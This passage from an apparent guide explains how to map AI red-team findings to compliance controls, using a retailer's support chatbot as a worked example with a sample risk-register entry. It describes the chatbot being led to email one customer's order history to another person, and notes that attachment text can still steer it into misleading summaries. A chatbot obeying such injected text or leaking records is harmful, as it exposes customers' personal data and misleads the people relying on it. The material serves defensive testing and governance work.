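Compliance staff work from lists of controls and may never have seen the OWASP and ATLAS identifiers that the retailer's red team used to label its finding. A crosswalk maps those identifiers to controls, and OWASP's appendix to its 2026 list is a short one.

OWASP's larger industry crosswalk includes compliance frameworks such as the EU AI Act and ISO standards. OWASP suggests using it to find the controls that address a particular risk and to look for gaps in coverage. To find controls, the retailer would look up those matched to LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency, read each one, and keep only those the finding provides evidence about.

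In the second use, the compliance team starts with a list of the controls it claims to have and checks which of them have been tested. A control with no findings against it may be sound, or nobody may have tried to break it. This use is probably more helpful to the retailer, since the first only organises what the retailer already knows.

In *Advancing AI Red Teaming*, Gautam describes how HackerOne automates the first use. The company's reports match each accepted finding to frameworks that include the NIST framework and ATLAS, replacing spreadsheets that people filled in inconsistently. Gautam also observes that when a finding doesn't explain how exploitable the weakness is, compliance teams fall back on cautious interpretations, so different departments end up with different priorities for repairs.

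Automatic mappings go out of date like any others. Gautam gives August 2026 as the start of the EU's high-risk duties, but the Omnibus has since moved that date. The product classified findings under OWASP's 2025 list, which now has a successor.

### A mapping does not show that a control works

The main objection to crosswalks is that they show only which controls a test relates to. The retailer's chatbot leaked in the first test and the access rule held in the retest, but both tests map to the same controls. A manager who saw only the mapping couldn't tell whether the system had been fixed.

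Checklists can show that a company tested its system without showing how the system performed. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* lists yes-or-no items for demonstrating compliance, including whether the company has completed and recorded robustness test reports. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if those reports show that its system failed. The item is still useful because a provider that answers no has no reports to examine.

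Gautam states that HackerOne's mapping is not regulatory certification and "does not guarantee compliance". He adds that governance teams often map controls to systems that nobody has tested against an attacker. HackerOne sells such tests, so it has an interest in saying this. Its survey of 303 security leaders, all at companies with at least $250 million in revenue, found that fewer than half of security teams test continuously for prompt injection. The survey is weak evidence about smaller companies, but there is little reason to expect them to test more.

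Auditors deal with the problem by asking two questions about a control, whether it would meet its purpose if it worked as described and whether it did work over a period of time. For the access rule, the first question includes whether the rule covers every route to the records. The original fix covered tickets, and the customer chat window needed its own check. On the second question, the eight refusals in the retest are a good start, but several months of logs showing that the rule refused every improper request would be much better.

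### The retailer's finding as a compliance entry

The details below are invented and continue the earlier finding. A compliance officer could put this in the company's risk register and refer to the technical write-up for the rest.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Finding** | RT-2026-014: the support chatbot could email one customer's order history to another person |
| **Obligation** | GDPR Article 32, security of personal data; retailer's policy on customer records |
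| **Control** | The chatbot may open only the records of the customer whose ticket it is handling. Missing on 16 November 2026; live since 30 November. |
| **Framework references** | NIST AI RMF 1.0, Measure 2.7; ISO/IEC 42001:2023, corrective action; CSA AI Controls Matrix, identity and access management |
| **Evidence** | First test: 6 leaks in 20 sessions. Retest on 27 November: 8 improper requests, all refused. Live logs since 1 September: no improper requests found; no earlier logs exist. |
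| **Owner** | Head of customer service for the risk; head of engineering for the access rule |
| **Deadline** | Repair complete. Review alerts monthly; reassess by 26 February 2027 or before adding any tool. |
| **Residual risk** | Text in an attachment can still direct the chatbot, for example to write a misleading summary. Owner accepts this until the February review. |
| **Notification** | None for the test, which used invented customers. If the event were real: notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless risk to the customer is unlikely; tell the customer if the risk is high; record the breach either way. No serious-incident report under the AI Act, because the chatbot is not high-risk. |

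The log search is the weakest evidence in the entry. If the chatbot gained its email tool in March, no records survive from six months of the tool's use, and an outsider could have found the same flaw in that time. The retailer has no known breach to report. But the head of customer service should know about this gap before signing, because accepting the residual risk also means accepting the uncertainty about a past breach.
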